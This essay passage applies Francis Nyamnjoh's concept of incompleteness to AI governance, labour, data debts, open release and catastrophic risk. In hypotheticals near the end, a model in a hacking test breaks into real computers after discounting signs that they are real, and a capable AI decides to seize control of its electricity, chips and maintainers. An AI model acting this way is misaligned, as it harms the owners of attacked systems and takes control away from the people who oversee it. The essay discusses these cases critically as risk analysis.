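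Mbong's review of the novel appeared on 3 November 2024, the day before the chat, so Nyamnjoh had already written about machines that offer power to the person they serve when Gemini told him that it was merely a tool and a partner. The novel is not evidence that real machines will behave like its nanobots, but it suggests that he trusts AI less than his politeness towards Gemini implies. He could have raised the novel's central worry by asking Gemini what it would do if its user's interests conflicted with its owner's.

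### The solitary king

Nyamnjoh appears not to have published an essay or interview devoted to AI in 2025 or 2026. *Reimagining African Scholarship: A Convivial Approach Beyond the Single Story* (Nyamnjoh, 2025) has the same main title as the keynote and covers most of the same themes. The last of its three parts celebrates Chakava and indigenous publishing. The publisher's description lists a discussion of African publishing in the digital age but does not mention AI. *Navigating Hope* (Nyamnjoh, 2025) connects optimism with human incompleteness and unequal encounters.

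AI appears again in his 2026 novel, *The Gilded Cage Falls*. According to The Helsinki Notebooks, its central figure is Griddy Hunter-Bounty, a solitary king who believes he is complete and rules a desolate winner-takes-all empire. He uses a lethal AI technology to keep the world at a distance. Wintershawl, who stands for Ubuntu and incompleteness, makes him see how isolated and melancholy he has become.

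This gives AI a new role in Nyamnjoh's thought. Griddy uses AI to avoid people, unlike the diviners in the juju essay, who use phones to reach them. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides, and a ruler with obedient machines would need fewer of them. He would still be incomplete, since he would depend on the machines and whoever maintains them, but his subjects would lose one of their main ways of restraining him.

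In the story, as The Helsinki Notebooks describes it, the illusion breaks because Griddy is unhappy. That is a fragile basis for political hope, because a king who enjoyed his own company would have no reason to listen to Wintershawl.

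## What incompleteness offers debates on AI risk and governance

Nyamnjoh appears to have made no detailed proposal for governing AI, so most of what his framework offers on the subject has to be inferred. He came closest in his 2023 Frankfurt abstracts, where he argued against "superpower games" between people and their technologies.

### Races, replacement and control

Companies and states that race to build the most capable AI treat supremacy as something they can achieve. On Nyamnjoh's view nobody can, because the winner would still need chips, electricity, workers and customers. That is a reason to distrust anyone who promises final victory, but a competitor could accept it and keep racing for fear that a less careful rival would otherwise win. Nyamnjoh's advice addresses the ambition for supremacy but not this fear, and reducing the fear would probably take an agreement that each side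 could check.

Gagliardone's (2026) lecture on AI in Africa, *Flows Before Borders*, does not cite Nyamnjoh, but it describes rival companies operating side by side. An employee at a Johannesburg data centre told Gagliardone that forty centimetres of concrete separate Google's facility from Huawei's. He thinks African countries can gain from hosting both while other states harden their borders. These countries may be able to use the competition between the two companies to get better terms, but only as long as both companies and their governments tolerate it.

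Incompleteness also casts doubt on plans to replace people with machines, since a system that takes over someone's job still depends on people elsewhere. This is little comfort to whoever lost the job. If a firm dismisses a hundred translators and hires five people to check a machine's output, it still needs people, but at least ninety-five of the translators have lost their jobs there.

Nyamnjoh's objection to mastery is more compatible than it looks with AI safety researchers' aim of keeping people able to correct an AI system or switch it off. Complete mastery would mean understanding everything a system does and never losing control of it, and Nyamnjoh thinks nobody achieves such mastery over any extension. Someone who agrees has good reason to keep an off switch, to have several people watching, and to plan for when both fail. Nyamnjoh does not draw this conclusion, and his dislike of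 hierarchy between people and technologies could even lead a reader to the opposite one, that people should restrain machines less. The cautious reading is much better while nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will do.

### Debts to workers, communities and healers

The idea of debt applies more directly to how companies build AI. Gagliardone describes people in Kenya who labelled data and removed disturbing posts for Meta through an outsourcing firm, Sama. They worked ten-hour shifts under digital surveillance for a fraction of European or North American pay, and developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The bioethicist Jantina de Vries, whom Piotrowska (2026) interviewed for *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy*, thinks people often discuss such jobs too simply. She wants workers to have protection, psychological support and stable employment,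 but points out that the jobs also provide income where there are few alternatives. Nyamnjoh's idea suits this mixed case because a company can help people by hiring them and still owe them for the harm the work caused.

With data, the lender is harder to identify. Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the University of Cape Town who studies African thought and new technologies, takes up the problem in *Beyond a buzzword* (2025). One person's data can affect other people, and companies learn most by combining the records of whole populations, so one person cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. In Francis Nyamnjoh's terms, this suggests that AI companies owe something to communities as well as to individuals.

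Communities that are owed a debt for their data may still have no means of collecting it. A 2021 draft of a South African policy declared that data generated in the country belonged to it, but the final version, published in 2024, instead praised the free flow of data across borders. Gagliardone grants that corporate lobbying may explain the change, but he argues that ownership would have brought South Africa little anyway, because the value of data lies in being able to use it and the largest companies could manage without South Africa's. This is a serious difficulty for an ethics of debt. The people who lent Tutuola's Skull his body parts could have left him without a body by refusing, whereas a country with a moral claim has very little leverage over a borrower that can do without its data.

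Gagliardone would rather see African countries pool data for particular purposes, such as health, farming and language. Some researchers already do something like this by training models on families of related languages, which provides more text than any one language could. The approach is convivial in Nyamnjoh's sense, since each language community gets a better tool by relying on the others.

In the keynote on African scholarship, Nyamnjoh urges scholars to share their ideas even though others may steal them. Later in the same discussion, he tells them to choose carefully whom they share with because of the risk of premature appropriation. A university deciding whether to let an AI company train on its unpublished theses could use this advice to support either decision.

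Nyamnjoh is more specific about neglected traditions of knowledge, and here he mentions AI himself. In his lecture on healing, he discusses a 1979 survey by Daniel Noni Lantum, a Cameroonian professor of community health and traditional chieftain. Lantum asked 120 medical and health technician students why so many patients preferred traditional healers and what healers should change. Lantum wanted healers to improve what worked and discard what did not. Nyamnjoh then turns to the World Health Organization's first summit on traditional medicine, in August 2023, which promoted AI as a way to search data on traditional medicine for practices worth testing. He calls this "hardly surprising" and then discusses the problem of companies that turn Indigenous remedies into tablets for profit.

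An AI search of this kind could win healers some recognition, or it could give a drug company faster access to their remedies. Nyamnjoh hopes that intellectual property rights will help, and his account of debt implies that the terms should be set before the search begins. Lantum's standard should also apply to the results. A promising pattern in the data is a reason to run a trial, which the remedy may still fail.

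### Monopoly and circulation

Nyamnjoh warns against monopoly, and a handful of companies control the most capable AI models. He also wants what people borrow to circulate, so he might seem to favour releasing models for anyone to run and modify. Open release would let a university in Yaoundé adapt a model without a foreign company's permission, but it would also let a criminal remove the model's safeguards and use it to break into a hospital's computers.

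Nyamnjoh's 2020 list of technologies of self-extension includes nuclear weapons, which few people would want to circulate more freely. Anyone applying his principle to AI needs a way to tell which powers should spread, which should be limited to a few supervised holders and which nobody should have, but he does not supply one. Opponents of monopoly and people worried about catastrophic misuse often disagree about this, and both could claim his support.

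### The Cape Town project and other readers

The main institution to take up Nyamnjoh's idea is the EthicsLab at the University of Cape Town, which de Vries directs. Nyamnjoh and de Vries hold a grant from Wellcome, the British health research charity. According to Wellcome's *Incompleteness and the ethics of new and emerging health technologies*, the project brings together African scholars in the humanities to consider personhood and community, the kinds of diversity that matter in bioethics, and whether bioethicists have a duty to be activists. In the interview on convivial scholarship, Mohan and Nyamnjoh discuss how the project began. De Vries knew the ethics of biomedicine, Nyamnjoh came from the humanities and social sciences, and they wrote the proposal together. Nyamnjoh gives Covid-19 as an example of a problem that does not belong to any single discipline.

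The EthicsLab lists AI as one of the programme's areas, along with neuroscience and genomics, though Wellcome's summary does not mention it. The summary describes conviviality as "living together in a world of kindness where everybody belongs", which is gentler than Nyamnjoh's version, in which encounters change the people involved. The approach it describes also does not assume that "anybody knows best". That is a sensible way to begin a discussion about what sort of life people want with new technology. It is less useful for judging whether a diagnostic program misses tumours, because some people may well be better qualified than others to answer that question.

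The programme offers residencies, retreats, webinars and small grants. *Shaping the future of technology ethics from Africa* (Anye Nyamnjoh, 2025) describes two of the retreats. One brought African and Latin American scholars together to compare their regions' experiences of AI and colonialism, and the other gathered writers, artists and literary scholars to discuss how AI affects originality and authorship. These activities give people valuable time to think together, but they do not yet provide a procedure that a regulator could adopt.

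In *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* (2024), De Vries criticises scholars for treating Ubuntu as a settled formula and applying it to everything from AI to the environment, although African philosophers disagree about what it means and some feminists think it protects patriarchy. She turns to incompleteness because it calls for curiosity about other people's views and draws attention to how one place's development depends on another's underdevelopment. She mentions generative AI only in passing, as one of the technologies that African theories of movement and encounter could help people understand. Scholars could start applying incompleteness as a formula too, as she says they do with Ubuntu.

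*Techno-Ethics and Feminist AI* (Thiel, 2026), the introduction to a blog series on feminist AI in Africa, makes fuller use of incompleteness. Thiel draws on Nyamnjoh, partly through de Vries, to resist dividing the world into African and Western. She argues that broad talk of "data colonialism" can hide how digital technology has affected Africans differently according to gender, class and ability.

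In the same series, Mpho Primus and Siri Lamoureaux apply incompleteness to language models in CASTAC's *Automating Language, Losing Relationality*. Most Bantu languages, including Sesotho, use tone to distinguish words and grammatical forms, but the spelling systems devised by colonial-era linguists omit it. A model that learns mainly from written text therefore misses part of the meaning. Primus and Lamoureaux want developers to include speech, gesture, storytelling and music, and to let native speakers annotate cultural meanings. They say that accepting incompleteness, rather than trying to capture a whole language, can be an ethical stance. Their advice is in slight tension with this, since recordings of speech and gesture would capture more of the language than text does. It is still the clearest case of Nyamnjoh's idea accompanying a proposal to change how a technology is built.

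Other writers use Nyamnjoh more briefly. In *African Studies Keyword*, an essay on what it means to be human, Lee (2025) cites his comparison of digital technology with juju in one sentence, alongside another scholar's comparison with witchcraft. Piotrowska contrasts incompleteness with the way people promote AI as a source of automation and final answers. She ends by calling for AI ethics with "solidarity, memory and incompleteness at its core", but does not say how this would change an engineer's work.

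### The Ubuntu test

Anye Nyamnjoh's *Beyond a buzzword* offers a good test for writing of this kind, which is whether Ubuntu changes how scholars think about AI or merely gives existing approaches "a warmer cultural tone". He finds that papers commonly list problems such as bias and privacy, present Ubuntu as the alternative to individualism, praise care and solidarity, and stop there.

He also finds exceptions. Some scholars use Ubuntu to redefine privacy, so that ethical use of data requires collective oversight as well as individual consent. Others use it to argue that companies that leave AI's environmental costs to African communities are breaking a moral bond as well as exploiting weak regulation. He admits that the environmental argument barely addresses procedures. In a seminar abstract from November 2025, Anye Nyamnjoh says that uncritical use of Ubuntu "risks tokenism" and that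 he wants Ubuntu to help shift power. He and the political theorist Scott Timcke return to the problem in Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), which compares eight ways of talking about AI on the continent. They argue that, at its weakest, talk of Ubuntu makes AI ethics more diverse without changing who controls infrastructure, capital and standards.

Neither piece discusses incompleteness, but the test applies equally well to it. Incompleteness is useful in thinking about African-language data, where it gives developers a reason to doubt that text is enough. It also helps with debt, because it directs attention to what a company still owes after someone has clicked "I agree". It adds less on races and monopoly, because arms-control negotiators and competition lawyers already had those worries and have spent decades on treaties, inspections and merger rules.

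### When only one side is convivial

In the discussion printed with the 2024 keynote, a listener playing devil's advocate asked whether people who do not accommodate others could take advantage of those who do, and whether conviviality could exist if only one side practised it. Nyamnjoh replied that convivial scholarship does not ignore inequality in universities, and that even CODESRIA, which exists to challenge academic hierarchies, works inside a zero-sum system. People can still pass for experts in African studies while ignoring African scholars. He recommended practising convivial scholarship unapologetically and confronting colleagues about their biases at conferences and seminars, as feminist scholars have done.

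This is a reasonable answer for a university, where scholars need one another's reviews, invitations and respect, so public embarrassment gives them some reason to change. A large AI company has much less reason to care what scholars think of it, and it can accept an invitation to talk, send a representative and change nothing.

The Kenyan content moderators got further by going to court. Gagliardone credits the stand that one of them, Daniel Motaung, took against Meta and Sama, and calls the Kenyan courts' ruling against Meta unprecedented. Nyamnjoh distrusts contests that produce a winner and a loser, as lawsuits usually do, but a lawsuit may be what persuades a stronger party to negotiate. His theory does not rule out courts, strikes or regulators, but it has to include them if conviviality is to work against a company that does not practise it.

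Elsewhere in the discussion, Nyamnjoh gives a more cunning answer when asked about research funding. He admits that money often comes with conditions, but says many researchers have learned to satisfy a funder while pursuing their own aims, even when the funder wants to control them. African users of foreign AI could do the same, taking what is useful and quietly turning it to their own purposes. But an AI company can watch how people use its product and quickly change the terms, whereas a research funder usually has to wait for the report.

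### Incomplete and still dangerous

Even if AI will always be incomplete, it could still threaten humanity. Arguments about catastrophic risk require only a machine that is better than its opponents at the things that matter, for long enough to do irreversible damage. A virus, for example, can cause a pandemic even though it cannot reproduce without a host's cells.

Nyamnjoh acknowledges that people with stronger juju have a better chance of controlling others. If power comes in degrees, an AI system could be far from all-powerful and still be much too powerful for the people it acts against to resist.

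Suppose a company tests how well an AI model can break into computers. The company tells the model that it is in a simulation, but a wrong setting has connected it to the internet. The model sees signs that its targets are real but discounts them and breaks in. Its limitations would not protect the owners of those computers. Its poor judgement would be part of the danger, because a model that understood where it was might stop.

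Nyamnjoh could answer that he has never called incomplete things harmless. On his account, colonial powers were as incomplete as anyone, and they did enormous harm. He would probably say the danger comes from power combined with an illusion of completeness. The imagined test fits this only partly. Discounting the warning signs looks like overconfidence, but the model's mistake begins with a false description that people gave it, so relying on others is part of what goes wrong.

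Nyamnjoh expects those who recognise their dependence to become more generous, but dependence can also be a motive for conquest, so it would not be enough for a machine to know that it is incomplete. Gemini described itself to him as a work in progress, and a much more capable system could do so quite accurately. It might recognise that it needs electricity, chips and people to maintain them, and decide to take control of all three. States that depend on foreign oil have sometimes reasoned similarly.

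### A ban on superintelligence

Nyamnjoh's idea of incompleteness can help people question a proposed AI law, but it is not enough to decide how to vote on it. Imagine a bill that would outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, along with any system that has traits likely to lead to it. A follower of Nyamnjoh could support the bill as a refusal to let anyone pursue godlike power. Another could oppose it because Nyamnjoh wants people to keep extending themselves and lists immobility, along with monopoly, among the dangers. Both could usefully ask who would choose the forbidden traits, whether the government would exempt its own armed forces, and what say people in other countries would have in a decision that affects them. But a legislator also has to judge how likely a catastrophe is, whether a ban would prevent it, and what the world would lose by waiting, and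 incompleteness does not answer those questions.
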